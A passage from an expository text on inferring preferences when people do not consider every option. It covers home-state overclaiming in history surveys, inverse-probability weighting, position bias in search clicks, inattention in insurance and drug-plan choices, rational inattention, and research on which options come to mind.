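Putnam and colleagues were mainly interested in another question, in which they asked participants what percentage their home state had contributed to US history. The average answer ranged from 9 percent in Iowa to 41 percent in Virginia, and the fifty averages added up to 907 percent. Participants saw a reminder in the question that the total for all states should be 100, according to Washington University in St. Louis' *Sorry Virginia, U.S. history isn't all about you*. People from other states gave Virginia 24 percent.

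Outsiders exaggerate too. The gaps on the university's map add up to 334 points, so outsiders' ratings of the fifty states must total about 570 percent. Sorting the percentages removes this inflation, because someone who doubles every number still puts the states in the same order, but it doesn't remove a preference for one's own state. Virginians rate Virginia 18 points higher than outsiders do, and the gap is 12 points for Kansas and 4 for Missouri. These gaps are direct evidence against the model's assumption that participants share a single set of utilities.

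Uneven loyalty can make an upper bound false. In another invented case, suppose everyone considers all fifty states and outsiders value them all equally. Residents of 49 states put their home state first half the time and otherwise choose evenly among the rest. Residents of the remaining state have no home-state loyalty and choose evenly among all fifty. Each state supplies 2 percent of the sample. If the ratings question never shows people their own state, the fitted utilities will all be equal.

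The state without loyal residents comes first on 1.04 percent of lists, so its upper bound without the correction is 50 × 0.0104 = 0.52, even though everyone considered it. The bound is too low because half of the other participants rank their own state first, and the fitted utilities don't reflect that.

This effect is unlikely to explain the Missouri result by itself. In the example, the upper bound falls to 0.11 only if residents of the other states put their own state first 91 percent of the time. Such strong loyalty is hard to reconcile with how often participants named Massachusetts and Virginia. A milder bias combined with a difference in decisiveness could still explain the result.

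A state's own residents can also raise its upper bound. Washington University in St. Louis reports that the survey sampled 50 to 60 people per state. If six Kansans rank Kansas first, they add 0.10 to its upper bound, assuming Kansas has an average weight. The same increase would make up a third of a bound of 0.30. The survey also sampled states about equally despite their different populations, so the probabilities describe its participants and not the American population.

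Living in a state affects attention as well. Residents study its history at school and visit its museums. Suppose every Kansan and one in ten other participants think of Kansas. Then about 12 percent of participants consider Kansas, and one in six of them is a Kansan, who probably rates it higher than the others do. A Kansan may also be quicker to think of Nebraska or Missouri, so the states may not come to mind independently. Upper bounds based on first places hardly depend on independence if few people drop out, but the relative bounds depend on it.

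Some evidence suggests that memory and judgement are linked in this way. *Expanded taxonomies of human memory* describes a study in which Yamashiro and Roediger asked people to estimate the contributions of three states, including their own. The more people could recall about their home state relative to the others, the more they overstated its influence. Yamashiro and Roediger attribute this to the availability heuristic, the habit of judging importance by how easily examples come to mind. The finding is a correlation, and pride in a state might lead people to learn more about it.

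If participants use the availability heuristic, the ratings don't fully separate value from memory either. Seeing the word "Missouri" makes a participant consider the state but doesn't supply any facts about it. Someone who can't recall anything that happened there will probably give it a low percentage, and the model will treat this as low utility.

A lapse of attention doesn't seem to explain the exaggeration, however. Half of the participants took a quiz on US history before estimating their home state's contribution, and the other half took it afterwards. The quiz was meant to remind people how much history happened outside their state. If they had overestimated their state's contribution only because they forgot about the other states, the reminder should have lowered their estimates, but the average was 18.1 percent in both groups. Either residents really judge their state to be more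 important, or the quiz was too weak a reminder.

A follow-up in 12 states, *Collective overclaiming is related to collective narcissism and numeracy*, found that people claimed more for their home state if they scored higher on collective narcissism, an inflated regard for one's own group, and less if they were better with numbers. Poor numeracy does little harm to the analysis of the fifty states if it only inflates the percentages. An inflated regard for home matters more, because it changes how people rank the states.

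The survey recorded where participants live, so an analyst could relax the assumption that all participants share the same utilities. The model could give each participant's home state extra utility and its own consideration probability, using the home-state ratings to help estimate the extra utility. This would account for loyalty to one's own state, but not for a Kansan's better memory for neighboring states.

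## Using differences in exposure to separate attention from taste

Living in Kansas affects both how readily a person thinks of the state and how highly they rate it, so comparing Kansans with other people can't separate attention from taste. An observer needs something that changes whether people notice an option but not how much they like it, or the reverse.

A window display could do this for a library. The two libraries described earlier had identical records, including visits without a loan. In one, readers considered novel A with probability 0.2 and B with probability 0.9, and preferred A by 4 to 1. In the other, the probabilities were 0.5 and 0.84, and readers preferred B by 4 to 1. Suppose each library puts A in its window for a month, which doubles the chance that a reader considers it.

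| | Borrow A | Borrow B | Borrow nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either library, no display | 16.4% | 75.6% | 8% |
| Readers prefer A, display | 32.8% | 61.2% | 6% |
| Readers prefer B, display | 32.8% | 67.2% | 0% |

Loans of A double in both places, but loans of B fall by 14.4 points where readers prefer A and by only 8.4 points where they prefer B. A librarian who sees the fall of 14.4 points can work out how many readers consider each novel and how many of those who consider both choose A. The display doubled the number of readers who considered both novels and borrowed A, and each extra reader in that group is a loan that B lost, so the group must have been 14.4 percent of readers before the display. Everyone who considers B either borrows it or takes A instead, so 75.6 + 14.4 = 90 percent of readers consider B. The remaining 2 percent who borrowed A had considered only A. Since one reader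 in ten misses B, 20 percent must consider A. So 18 percent consider both, and 14.4/18, or 80 percent, of them choose A.

This works only if the display doesn't affect whether people notice B and doesn't make anyone like A more. Some readers might take a place in the window as a staff recommendation. Economists call this kind of assumption an exclusion restriction, because it excludes a variable from either taste or attention. *Discrete Choice under Risk with Limited Consideration* cites a 2008 study of computer sales by Goeree, who assumed that advertising affects only which computers people consider and that processor speed affects only which they prefer. Abaluck and Adams-Prassl (2021), in *What Do Consumers Consider Before They Choose?*, are sceptical of such assumptions. Advertising may do more than tell people that a product exists, and a shopper who decides rationally what to look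 at will take prices into account.

### Counting rare comparisons more often

An observer who knows how likely each comparison was to enter the data can correct for differences in these probabilities with *inverse-probability weighting*. A comparison that had a 0.1 probability of appearing counts ten times, for itself and nine others that didn't appear.

Suppose a library has 1,000 students and 1,000 retired readers. Its app shows novels A and B to a random half of the students and a random tenth of the retired readers, and asks which they prefer. Students prefer A by 4 to 1, and retired readers prefer B by 4 to 1.

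| Readers | Chance of being asked | Answers | Answers for A | Weight | Weighted answers | Weighted answers for A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 0.5 | 500 | 400 | 2 | 1,000 | 800 |
| Retired | 0.1 | 100 | 20 | 10 | 1,000 | 200 |
| All | | 600 | 420 | | 2,000 | 1,000 |

The raw answers favour A by 70 percent to 30. The weighted answers split evenly, which is correct for the whole library.

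The general argument is short. Let $y_n$ be 1 if reader n prefers A and 0 otherwise. Let $O_n$ be 1 if that reader's comparison appears in the data, which happens with probability $\pi_n$. On average, $O_n$ equals $\pi_n$, so

$$E\left[\sum_n \frac{O_n\, y_n}{\pi_n}\right] = \sum_n \frac{\pi_n\, y_n}{\pi_n} = \sum_n y_n$$

The expected weighted count equals the count the library would get by asking everyone. The argument requires that the observer know each probability, and that the probabilities account for any way in which a comparison's outcome affects whether it appears. The app meets the second condition because it picks readers at random within each group.

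The probabilities must also be greater than zero, since the formula divides by them. If the app never asked retired readers, every answer would come from a student, and A would win 80 percent of the time under any weights because there would be no retired readers' answers to multiply. Weighting failed for the same reason in the library where only fans of A's author thought of A, because everyone else had zero probability of comparing the two novels.

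### Moving search results around

Search engines have the same problem with clicks, because people are less likely to look at results further down the page. Chen and colleagues cite a 2017 paper by Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel that applies inverse weights to search rankings, handling each result's position like a treatment in a medical trial.

The usual model of position bias, as Ramirez Milian and Oosterhuis (2026), in *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model*, set it out, is a product:

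$$P(\text{click on } i \text{ at position } k) = \theta_k \times a_i$$

Here $\theta_k$ is the chance that a user examines position k, and $a_i$ is the chance that a user who examines result i finds it attractive. Dividing the click rate by $\theta_k$, which is inverse-probability weighting again, gives $a_i$.

This method requires many more showings for results that few people examine. Each showing adds a variance of $a_i/\theta_k - a_i^2$ to the weighted count. For a result that half of users find attractive, the analyst needs 19 times as many showings for the same precision when a tenth of users examine the position as when everyone does, and 199 times as many when one in a hundred does.

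The analyst also has to estimate $\theta_k$. Suppose result X is always at the top and gets clicks 40 percent of the time, while Y is always second and gets clicks 20 percent of the time. X may be twice as attractive, or users may look at the second position half as often. The analyst can distinguish these explanations by swapping the two results for some randomly chosen users. If Y then gets 40 percent at the top and X gets 20 percent in second place, position explains the whole difference. If X still gets 40 percent in second place, position explains none of it.

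Swaps determine only the ratios among the $\theta_k$ and among the $a_i$. Doubling every $\theta_k$ and halving every $a_i$ leaves the predicted clicks unchanged, so the analyst has to fix one value by convention, for instance by assuming that everyone examines the top result. The convention doesn't affect how the results are ordered, but the analyst can't learn from swaps how many people overlook the top result.

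In *Unidentified and Confounded*, Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke (2025) worked out how much swapping is necessary. They studied a type of model that companies such as Airbnb and Yandex use in search. Like YouTube Music's correction, such a model estimates the effect of position separately and leaves it out when ranking. Earlier researchers had noticed that these models got worse when trained on clicks from a better search engine.

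A good search engine that always shows the same ranking never swaps results between positions. To separate position from relevance without using any information about the results' content, the analyst needs all the positions to be linked, directly or indirectly, by results that have appeared at more than one of them. If some results have appeared first and second, and others second and third, the analyst can compare the first position with the third through the second. But if results only move between positions 1 and 2 or between 3 and 4, the analyst can't compare the top two positions with the bottom two.

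The comparison can also use similar results instead of identical ones. If two pages have nearly the same features, such as how often they contain the search terms, and a small change in features can't produce a large jump in relevance, then the difference in their clicks must come mostly from position. Hager and colleagues tested this with a million simulated search sessions, using queries and pages from Microsoft's Bing. The model that assigned each page its own relevance value failed when the ranking never changed, but succeeded once some results were randomly swapped. Models that used the pages' features succeeded even with a fixed ranking.

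Those successes came when the models had the correct form. When Hager and colleagues fitted a linear model to users whose tastes were not linear, or withheld 36 of the 136 features that the search engine had used, the estimates of position bias were wrong, and they were worse when the ranking varied less. Weighting each page by the inverse of how often it had appeared at each position reduced the error when there was some randomisation. It did not help when the ranking was fixed, because a page that never appears in second place provides no data there to weight, just as a survey that reaches no retired readers cannot be weighted to represent them.

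Ramirez Milian and Oosterhuis point out that most methods report a single number for each position and each result, even though very different numbers may fit the clicks equally well. Their model instead estimates a range of plausible values. They acknowledge, however, that fitting the clicks as closely as possible tends to shrink each range to a single point, so the ranges are only a rough guide to uncertainty. The model also treats the ranges for position and attractiveness as independent, although the same clicks imply that if people examine second place more often than the analyst thinks, the results there must be less attractive.

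Knowing how often people saw an option is also not enough if the options shown beside it differ. Krause and Oosterhuis distinguish overexposure, where a system shows some items more than others, from competition, where it tends to show an item beside strong or weak rivals. Suppose two equally good books, each with a weight of 1, are each shown to 1,000 readers. One always appears beside a bestseller with a weight of 9, and the other beside an unpopular book with a weight of 1/9. Under the logit rule, 100 readers choose the first book and 900 choose the second. Weighting by exposure doesn't correct this gap, because both books were shown equally often, but a choice model that includes the rival's weight in the denominator does.

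How well it does so depends on the assumed distribution of random error. Krause and Oosterhuis compare the logit rule with another model when both predict that people choose the better of two items 88.1 percent of the time. With a third item that takes 24.5 percent of choices, the logit rule predicts 9.0 percent for the weakest item and the other model predicts 5.3 percent. They therefore estimate the error distribution from the data. Their method recovered preferences more reliably than methods that assumed the wrong distribution, though they tested it on synthetic data, where the true preferences are known.

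### Wine purchases without a record of exposure

Chen and colleagues tried weighting where nobody had randomised anything. They used 311,089 transaction records from 23,721 customers of an online wine shop in Taiwan between 2021 and 2024. Customers averaged only 2.65 orders a year, so Chen and colleagues grouped the bottles into types by region, grape and price band. The utility of type j for customer i is

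$$u_{ij} = r_j + g_j + b_j + \lambda_i \cdot f_j + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

The first three terms are the values of the type's region, grape and price band. The list $f_j$ contains hidden traits that the method learns from which customers buy which types, and $\lambda_i$ measures how much customer i cares about each trait. The error $\varepsilon_{ij}$ has the distribution that gives the logit rule, so comparisons between two types follow the Bradley–Terry model.

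The method then finds the values that make the recorded comparisons most probable, weighting each comparison by $1/(\pi_j \pi_k)$. Here $\pi_j$ is the estimated probability that type j is "observable", meaning a customer could have encountered or considered it. A penalty on large values keeps the estimates from becoming extreme when there are few purchases.

To test the model, Chen and colleagues set aside one randomly chosen weekday's sales from each week and tried to predict which types customers would buy for the first time.

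| Recommendations based on | Share of a customer's new types found in ten recommendations | Share of top recommendations that the customer bought |
|---|---|---|
| Overall popularity | 7.6% | 3.0% |
| Full model | 9.1% | 4.1% |
| Region, grape and price only | 3.8% | 1.4% |
| Hidden traits only | 3.4% | 1.3% |

The full model beat the list of popular wines by a fifth on one measure and a third on the other. But Chen and colleagues don't report results for the full model without weights, so the improvement may have nothing to do with the correction for exposure. It could come entirely from the hidden traits, which let the shop tailor its recommendations to each customer.

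There is also a reason to doubt that the weights correct for exposure at all. The shop's records don't show which wines a customer saw. Besides counting every type a customer bought as preferred to every type they didn't, Chen and colleagues treat a pair as observable for any customer who bought exactly one of the two. Suppose that 1,000 customers all notice type X and 300 buy it, while only 50 notice type Z and 20 of them buy it. If purchases of the two are independent, the numbers are as follows:

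| | Bought only X | Bought only Z |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 customers | 294 | 14 |
| The 50 who noticed both | 9 | 14 |

Customers who noticed both types lean towards Z, but the method records a 21 to 1 preference for X. Weighting can't fix this, because the weight depends only on the pair. The 294 comparisons that X won and the 14 that Z won all get the same weight, so the ratio is still 21 to 1. The weights affect only how much this pair counts relative to other pairs when the model estimates the traits the pairs share.

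The measure of exposure is wrong too. It counts the pair as observable for 308 customers, when only 50 noticed both. It also changes when tastes change. If all customers notice both types and 2 percent buy Z, an increase from 30 to 50 percent in the share who like X enough to buy it raises the pair's measured observability from 31 to 50 percent, although true exposure stays at 100 percent. If 95 percent of customers bought each of two types, the pair would appear to have little exposure, because fewer than one customer in ten would buy exactly one of them. A log of which wines appeared on each customer's screen would avoid this problem, though it wouldn't show which ones the customer noticed.

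### When demand responds unevenly to prices

Abaluck and Adams-Prassl look for signs of inattention in how demand responds to prices. Their method needs neither a record of exposure nor a variable that affects only attention.

It relies on a symmetry that holds when people consider everything. Write $s_i$ for the share of people who buy product i and $p_j$ for the price of product j. Under the logit rule, if each extra dollar lowers a product's utility by β,

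$$\frac{\partial s_i}{\partial p_j} = \beta\, s_i\, s_j = \frac{\partial s_j}{\partial p_i}$$

A small rise in the price of j therefore sends as many buyers to i as the same rise in the price of i sends to j. This also holds for many other models of choice. The people who switch in either direction were almost indifferent between the two products, and about as many people slightly prefer i as slightly prefer j. The argument assumes that a dollar matters equally whichever product people spend it on.

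Inattention can break the symmetry between how each option's price affects demand for the other. Suppose an insurer renews customers' plans automatically, and only 40 percent of customers look at the alternatives in a given year. Those who look split evenly between their current plan and a rival, so the rival has 20 percent of all customers. If the rival's price rises by a dollar, 0.5 percent of those who look move back to the current plan, which is 0.2 percent of all customers. A dollar rise in the current plan's price moves the same 0.2 percent to the rival, but suppose it also prompts another 1 percent of all customers to look. Half of them choose the rival, so the rival gains 0.7 percent of all customers.

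The gap between 0.7 and 0.2 shows how attention responded. Let $\mu(p_0)$ be the share of customers who look when their current plan costs $p_0$. In this model, the rival's share is μ times the share it would have if everyone looked. The effects of price on people who were already looking are symmetric, so they cancel and leave

$$\frac{\partial s_j}{\partial p_0} - \frac{\partial s_0}{\partial p_j} = \frac{\mu'(p_0)}{\mu(p_0)}\, s_j$$

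Dividing the gap of 0.5 by the rival's 20 percent share gives 2.5 percent. The proportion of customers who look must therefore have risen by 2.5 percent of its former value, which matches the rise from 40 to 41.

This reveals the change in attention but not its level. To find the level, Abaluck and Adams-Prassl assume that everyone would look if the current plan became expensive enough, then add up the proportional changes in attention between today's price and that point. If the changes add up to 0.92 on a logarithmic scale, the share who look today is $e^{-0.92}$, or about 40 percent. An analyst who assumes a particular curve for attention needs as few as two prices.

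Abaluck and Adams-Prassl extend the method to shoppers who consider each product independently, with a probability that depends on its own price. The extension requires knowing how sales would change if a product became too expensive for anyone to buy, which gives much the same information as removing the product from the shelf.

An asymmetry is evidence of inattention only if the other assumptions hold, because it could also arise if people care more about a dollar spent on one product than on another. With ten products, there are 45 pairs of price effects to compare and only about ten unknown changes in attention, so an analyst can check whether the asymmetries fit the pattern that inattention would produce. Demand will also be symmetric if people overlook the same products whatever they cost, so symmetry isn't evidence that people consider everything. The method also assumes that unmeasured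 influences on attention are unrelated to unmeasured influences on taste.

### A test with hidden menus

Abaluck and Adams-Prassl tested the method on 149 Yale students, who each made 50 choices from ten products sold at the university bookstore. Each screen offered a random selection of the products at random prices, and students had to look at the screen for at least ten seconds. At the end, each student received the product they had picked on one randomly chosen screen, plus $25 minus its price.

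The experimenters made some products appear less often than others, and made every product more likely to appear when its price was high. They then tried to recover both the students' tastes and each product's chance of appearing from the 7,450 choices, without using the record of what was on each screen.

| | Drop in utility per dollar of price | Rise in log odds of appearing per dollar |
|---|---|---|
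| Using the true screens | 0.173 | 0.15 |
| Assuming students saw all ten products | 0.054 | – |
| Consideration model, maximum likelihood | 0.196 | 0.137 |
| Consideration model, fitted to the asymmetries | 0.157 | 0.133 |

Estimates based on the screens students actually saw imply that a price cut of about 4 dollars doubles the odds that a student picks a product. An analyst who assumed that students always saw all ten products would put the figure at about 13 dollars. Expensive products appeared more often and so were picked more often, which made students seem less sensitive to price than they were. The analyst would also conclude that students disliked the five products that rarely appeared. Both versions of the consideration model came close to the true effects of price.

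They did less well for individual products. When fitted to the asymmetries, the model greatly underestimated one common product's probability of appearing, by 2.7 standard errors. The utility estimates for rare products were imprecise, as expected, because students seldom had a chance to choose them.

This is good evidence that the method can separate taste from exposure when exposure follows the assumed rule. But the experimenters chose that rule, and it is the one their model assumes. They also varied what was on the screen, not what students noticed. A harder test would use shoppers whose attention to one product depends on the price of another.

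Abaluck and Adams-Prassl then applied the method to Medicare Part D, the US prescription drug insurance programme for older people. More than 90 percent of returning customers keep their plan each year. If they consider every plan each year, they must strongly dislike switching, and would undo any attempt to move them to a cheaper plan. Allowing for inattention, Abaluck and Adams-Prassl estimate that automatically moving everyone to a cheaper plan would bring almost no benefit on average, because people have to get used to a new plan, but that moving only those who would save at least 300 dollars would bring large benefits.

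### How inattention changes estimates of risk aversion

*Discrete Choice under Risk with Limited Consideration*, by Barseghyan, Molinari and Thirkettle, studies how 7,736 American households chose deductibles for car and home insurance. A lower deductible comes with a higher premium, and it is more attractive to households that are more averse to risk. For any two deductibles, there is a single level of risk aversion above which a household prefers the lower one.

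This ordering lets prices reveal attention. Take a simple case in which every household considers the low deductible but only some consider the high one. As insurance gets more expensive, more households prefer the high deductible, until eventually all of them do. If the share who choose it levels off at 80 percent, then 80 percent consider it. If 40 percent choose it at some lower price, half of the households that consider it must prefer it at that price. Repeating this at many prices gives the whole distribution of risk aversion. Barseghyan, Molinari and Thirkettle set out the assumptions behind this argument and what happens in the simple case if each one fails:

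| Assumption | If it fails |
|---|---|
| Prices vary independently of attitudes to risk | The distribution of attitudes is not identified, even if everyone considers everything |
| Prices vary enough to change everyone's preference | Attitudes are identified only over part of the range, and the consideration probability only within bounds |
| Consideration does not depend on attitudes to risk | Neither is identified if the link can take any form |
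| Consideration does not depend on price | Both are still identified if consideration jumps at a single price |

The premiums varied widely. For a 500-dollar deductible on collision insurance, which covers damage to the household's own car in a crash, the premium ranged from 53 dollars at the 1st percentile to 565 at the 99th. It is less certain that premiums varied independently of attitudes to risk. For example, if cautious people drive more safely and the insurer charges them less, price and taste are linked. Allowing risk aversion to differ with households' recorded characteristics changed the estimates little, but price and taste could still be linked through unrecorded characteristics.

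Choices of the 200-dollar deductible are unusually direct evidence that households did not weigh all the options. Lowering the deductible from 250 to 200 dollars cost as much as lowering it from 200 to 100. A household willing to pay that amount for 50 dollars of extra cover should have been even more willing to pay it again for another 100 dollars of cover. The 200-dollar deductible was therefore the best choice for almost no household, whatever its attitude to risk. Yet households chose it about as often as the 100-dollar and 250-dollar deductibles combined.

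Barseghyan, Molinari and Thirkettle explain this by estimating that households often failed to consider the better alternatives. According to their model, households always considered the 1,000-dollar deductible and considered the 500-dollar one 92 percent of the time. The 250-dollar deductible would have been the best choice for more households than any other, but households seldom considered it.

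The estimate of average risk aversion falls by about 32 percent if an analyst assumes that households consider nearly every option. At the higher estimate, a household would pay 431 dollars to avoid a one-in-ten chance of losing 1,000 dollars, compared with 300 dollars at the lower estimate. The estimate falls because an analyst who assumes full attention has to treat each choice of a high deductible as a sign that the household doesn't much mind risk. In the limited-attention model, some of those households dislike risk but never considered a lower deductible.

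The 200-dollar deductible may also be popular because some households looked at all five options but did not work out how much extra cover cost under each one. The model would count this mistake as inattention, and its estimates of risk aversion would then depend on a wrong explanation of households' choices.

In the version of their model where attention varies with taste, Barseghyan, Molinari and Thirkettle estimate that households indifferent to risk considered each safer deductible 15 percent less often than extremely risk-averse households did. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 2 to 21 percent, so the link could be very weak, but the estimates suggest that people are more likely to consider the options that suit them.

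## When people notice what they already value

In the insurance study, households that disliked risk seem to have considered the safer deductibles more often than other households did. Most of the methods described so far assume that people's tastes don't affect their attention. This assumption is questionable because people may focus on options they expect to be good, and because options that served them well in the past may come to mind more easily.

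### Spending attention where it should pay

Economists call the first idea *rational inattention*, after work by Christopher Sims in 2003. A person is unsure what the options are worth, and learning more takes effort, so she learns only as much as the likely improvement in her choice justifies. *Rational Inattention, Optimal Consideration Sets and Stochastic Choice* (Caplin, Dean and Leahy, 2018) shows that such a person will typically ignore some options altogether.

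In the model, a person maximises her expected utility minus λ times the amount of information she uses, so λ is the amount subtracted for each unit of information. The amount of information is zero if she would choose in the same way whatever the options were like, and it grows as her choices depend more closely on what the options are like.

Their simplest case has one good option, with utility $u_G$, and several bad ones, with utility $u_B$. Before she looks, the person gives option i a chance $\mu_i$ of being the good one. Number the options from the most promising to the least. She considers the first K of them, where K satisfies

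$$\mu_K > \frac{\mu_1+\dots+\mu_K}{K+\delta} \ge \mu_{K+1}, \qquad \delta = e^{(u_G-u_B)/\lambda}-1$$

If the least promising option passes the test on the left, she considers them all. The number δ is larger when more is at stake or when information is easier to get, and a larger δ makes the test easier to pass.

Suppose a reader is choosing between a crime novel, a historical novel and a western. She knows that exactly one is good, and judging by the covers, she thinks the chances that it is each of these are 50, 35 and 15 percent, respectively. A good novel is worth 1 more to her than a bad one, and λ is 1.44, so δ is 1. For K = 2, the fraction in the middle is 0.85/3, or about 0.28. The historical novel's chance of 0.35 is above this and the western's chance of 0.15 is below it, so she considers the first two novels and ignores the western.

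| Novel | Chance of being good, before she looks | How often she takes it | Chance of being good when she takes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crime | 50% | 76% | 57% |
| Historical | 35% | 24% | 57% |
| Western | 15% | Never | – |

The 0.28 is also the chance that the novel she considered and turned down was the good one. The western looks even less promising than that novel, so it isn't worth her attention. If she took the crime novel without thinking, she would have a 50 percent chance of a good read. Thinking raises this to 57 percent, a gain of 0.067 before subtracting 0.050 for the effort.

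If the western is the good novel, she will never take it, and no one will be able to tell from her loans that she missed anything. A librarian who assumes that she considered all three will conclude that she likes the western least, but one who knows δ and how she allocates attention can conclude only that she gave it at most a 25 percent chance of being good. Her neglect of the western is evidence of what she expected, and of the book's quality only to the extent that her expectations were accurate. She would consider the western if a review raised its chance of being good above 25 percent, or if a good novel mattered to her more than 2.2 times as much as it does now.

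Caplin and colleagues give an example with ten options, each 20 percent less likely to be good than the one before. With a λ of 1, the person considers only the first three, so about 45 percent of the time the good option is among the seven she ignores. Her choices also exaggerate the differences in how likely the three are to be good. By the paper's formula, she chooses the first option 3.9 times as often as the third, although it is only 1.6 times as likely to be good.

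People may even ignore an option that they expect to be better than the others on average. In another example from the paper, a safe option is certainly worth 5.5, and five risky options are each worth either 10 or 0 with equal probability, so they average 5. The options that the person considers depend on the cost of information:

| Cost of information (λ) | Options she considers |
|---|---|
| 30 | Only the safe one |
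| 20 | All six |
| 2 | Only the five risky ones |
| 1 | All six |

When information is very expensive, she takes the safe option without learning anything. When it is fairly cheap, she looks for a risky option worth 10, and there is a 97 percent chance that at least one exists. The safe option would then be useful only if all five risky options were worthless, and checking for that isn't worth the cost until information is even cheaper. At a cost of 2, an observer would see her neglect the option with the highest average value.

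Some of the earlier methods still partly work for a person like this. Caplin and colleagues point out that removing an ignored option doesn't change what she learns, which is similar to the property that defines an attention filter. But she also makes mistakes among the options she considers, so a single change in her choice is weaker evidence than in Masatlioglu and colleagues' model.

In laboratory experiments reported in *Experimental Tests of Rational Inattention* (2023), Dean and Nathaniel Neligh found that people adjust their attention to incentives as the theory predicts. However, their adjustments did not fit the formula that Caplin and colleagues assume for the effort of acquiring information. The 25 percent threshold in the example depends on that formula, so a real reader's threshold could be quite different.

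### Which options come to mind

The reader on her journey can see all three novels before she decides which to examine, but someone deciding what to cook has to think of the dishes first. *Generating options and choosing between them rely on distinct forms of value* (Morris, Phillips and colleagues, 2021) proposes that people use two kinds of value to think of options and choose among them. They remember roughly how good each dish has been, which takes almost no effort, and they can also work out how good it would be tonight, which takes longer. The remembered value brings a few dishes to mind, and people use the slower calculation to choose among them.

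This can be an efficient way to choose. Morris and colleagues simulated a person with 1,000 possible actions and 1,025 units of time, who needed 1 unit to evaluate an action and 25 to perform one. Unless past values predicted present ones perfectly, the person did best by considering between 2 and 12 actions.

Testing the idea on people required a situation in which past and present value differed. Participants imagined that they had just had dental surgery and had to avoid seeds, moist food and anything that needed much chewing. They had 30 seconds to choose a dinner, and then listed every food that had come to mind and rated each one. The analysis included 185 people.

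| | Above the midpoint of the scale | Below the midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Foods that came to mind: how much the person generally likes them | 66% | 13% |
| Foods that came to mind: how well they suit tonight | 49% | 33% |
| Foods finally chosen: how well they suit tonight | 85% | 3% |

People mostly thought of foods they liked, then chose the ones that suited the restrictions. In a follow-up with 105 people, general liking was about three times as strong a predictor of which foods came to mind as how often people ate them, so they weren't just thinking of what they usually eat.

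These figures rely on people remembering what they had thought of, and the experimenters couldn't know which foods never came to mind. Most people may also know more dishes they like than dishes they dislike. Morris and colleagues avoided this last problem by randomly assigning each month of the year between 1 and 12 points. Participants learned these values over 132 choices between pairs of months. The experimenters then asked them to name a month whose third letter comes late in the alphabet, and emphasised that the points had nothing to do with this task.

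In three experiments with 324, 373 and 326 people, months with more points still came to mind more often. The effect was small. The odds of thinking of a 12-point month were about 1.4 times those of thinking of a 1-point month in the first experiment, and about 1.3 times in the second, which repeated the first with a plan registered in advance. All three results were only moderately significant. Once a month had come to mind, its points had no detectable effect on whether people chose it.

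Bad options also come to mind more often if they are memorable. Across the three experiments, people thought of the months with the lowest values more often than those slightly above them. In a larger experiment with 1,787 people, half saw only months that lost points, and they showed no clear tendency to think of the months that lost least.

People find it hard to turn this habit off. Morris and colleagues asked some people which meal they would most want someone to cook for them, and others which they would least want. People looking for a bad meal were more than six times as likely to think of one they liked as people looking for a good meal were to think of one they disliked. Again, this may be only because people know more good meals than bad ones. A version with months showed a difference in the same direction, but Morris and colleagues call it preliminary because only one of its two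 batches of data gave a significant result.

How common something is also affects whether people think of it. Bear, Bensinger and colleagues (2018), in *What Comes to Mind?*, told 400 people about an invented hobby called flubbing and showed them how many minutes 100 people had spent on it. Some participants learned that flubbing was healthy and others that it was harmful. The first number of minutes that came to mind averaged 60 in the healthy version and 34 in the harmful one. Participants' estimates of the average they had seen differed much less, at 49 and 41.

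A model that multiplied how common an amount was by how good it was fitted the answers much better than a model that added the two. If options come to mind in the same way, people may think of an excellent but rare dish no more often than a common but mediocre one.

*The Development of the “First Thing That Comes to Mind” (2025)* later found a similar bias towards the ideal in experiments with 397 children and 189 adults. Participants learned about an invented tool whose quality depended on its length. At every age, the first example that came to mind was biased towards the ideal when participants learned only what made the tool better, but not when they learned only what made it worse. Together with the experiment on losses, this suggests that being good helps an option come to mind more than being bad keeps it out. If so, an option not coming to mind is weak evidence that the person dislikes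 it.

Value may not be the underlying cause of what comes to mind. Mills and Phillips (2022), in *What comes to mind?*, note that when people think of crimes, they think of murder before jaywalking. They asked people to name members of seven categories, such as zoo animals and vegetables, and asked other people to rate the members on various features. The features that best predicted which members came to mind tended to be those people found easiest to search by. Many of these features, such as being active by day, were unrelated to how good something is, and others, such as being dangerous, tended to go with being bad. On this account, liked foods come to mind because liking is central to how people think about food. Morris and colleagues would object that people should then be able to search for disliked foods just as easily, but apparently people can't. Either way, people seem to think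 first of dinners they like, but an observer can't assume the same of every kind of option.

### How much the link matters for inference

For some goods, how easily people recall an option is closely related to how much they value it. In *Retrieval-constrained valuation*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2021) asked 2,811 people to choose a favourite in one of several categories, such as fruit or fast-food chains, either from a menu or from memory. People chose McDonald's, apples and salmon more often from memory than from a menu. Another 256 people listed as many items as they could. The correlation between an item's ease of recall and its value ranged from 0.42 to 0.84 across six categories. Zhang and colleagues then used the consider-then-choose formula to combine the lists with the menu choices, which accounted for an average of 94 percent of the variation in what people chose from memory.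 Researchers can therefore measure attention and value separately even when the two are closely related.

PL+C allows this kind of correlation across options, but not the link in the library of fans, where the people who liked a novel most were the ones who considered it. The month experiments are direct evidence of such a link, because each participant learned different, randomly assigned values.

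A link as weak as the one in those experiments would cause little error. Suppose half of readers love a novel, and the other half don't care for it and consider it with probability 0.2. If loving the novel multiplies the odds of considering it by 1.4, the readers who love it consider it with probability 0.26 and make up 56 percent of those who consider it, compared with 50 percent of all readers. If loving it multiplied the odds by six, they would make up 75 percent of those who consider it, and an observer who relied on comparisons by those readers would greatly overstate the novel's appeal.

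Options can also bring each other to mind. *Associative Networks in Decision Making (2026)* describes a model in which each option initially comes to mind independently, as Manzini and Mariotti assume, and then reminds the person of any options they associate with it. If a novel and its sequel each initially come to mind with probability 0.2, and each reminds readers of the other, then readers consider both with probability 0.36 and never consider just one. A reader may therefore consider a dull sequel because she loved the first book.

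### Should ignoring an option count as a preference?

If people ignore some options because they expect little from them, an observer might treat their inattention as part of their preferences. Masatlioglu and colleagues, whose method infers preferences only from the options a person considered, "do not disagree with such attempts", but they add that a policymaker would then need a more concrete view of how the person's consideration set came about.

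Choices alone can't distinguish someone who has never heard of an option from someone who decided it wasn't worth inspecting, because the two can make identical choices from every menu.

The argument for counting inattention has three premises:

1. People give their attention to the options that they expect to repay it.
2. Someone who ignores an option therefore expects too little from considering it.
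3. This expectation is her own judgement about the option, and an observer should respect it as much as her choices.

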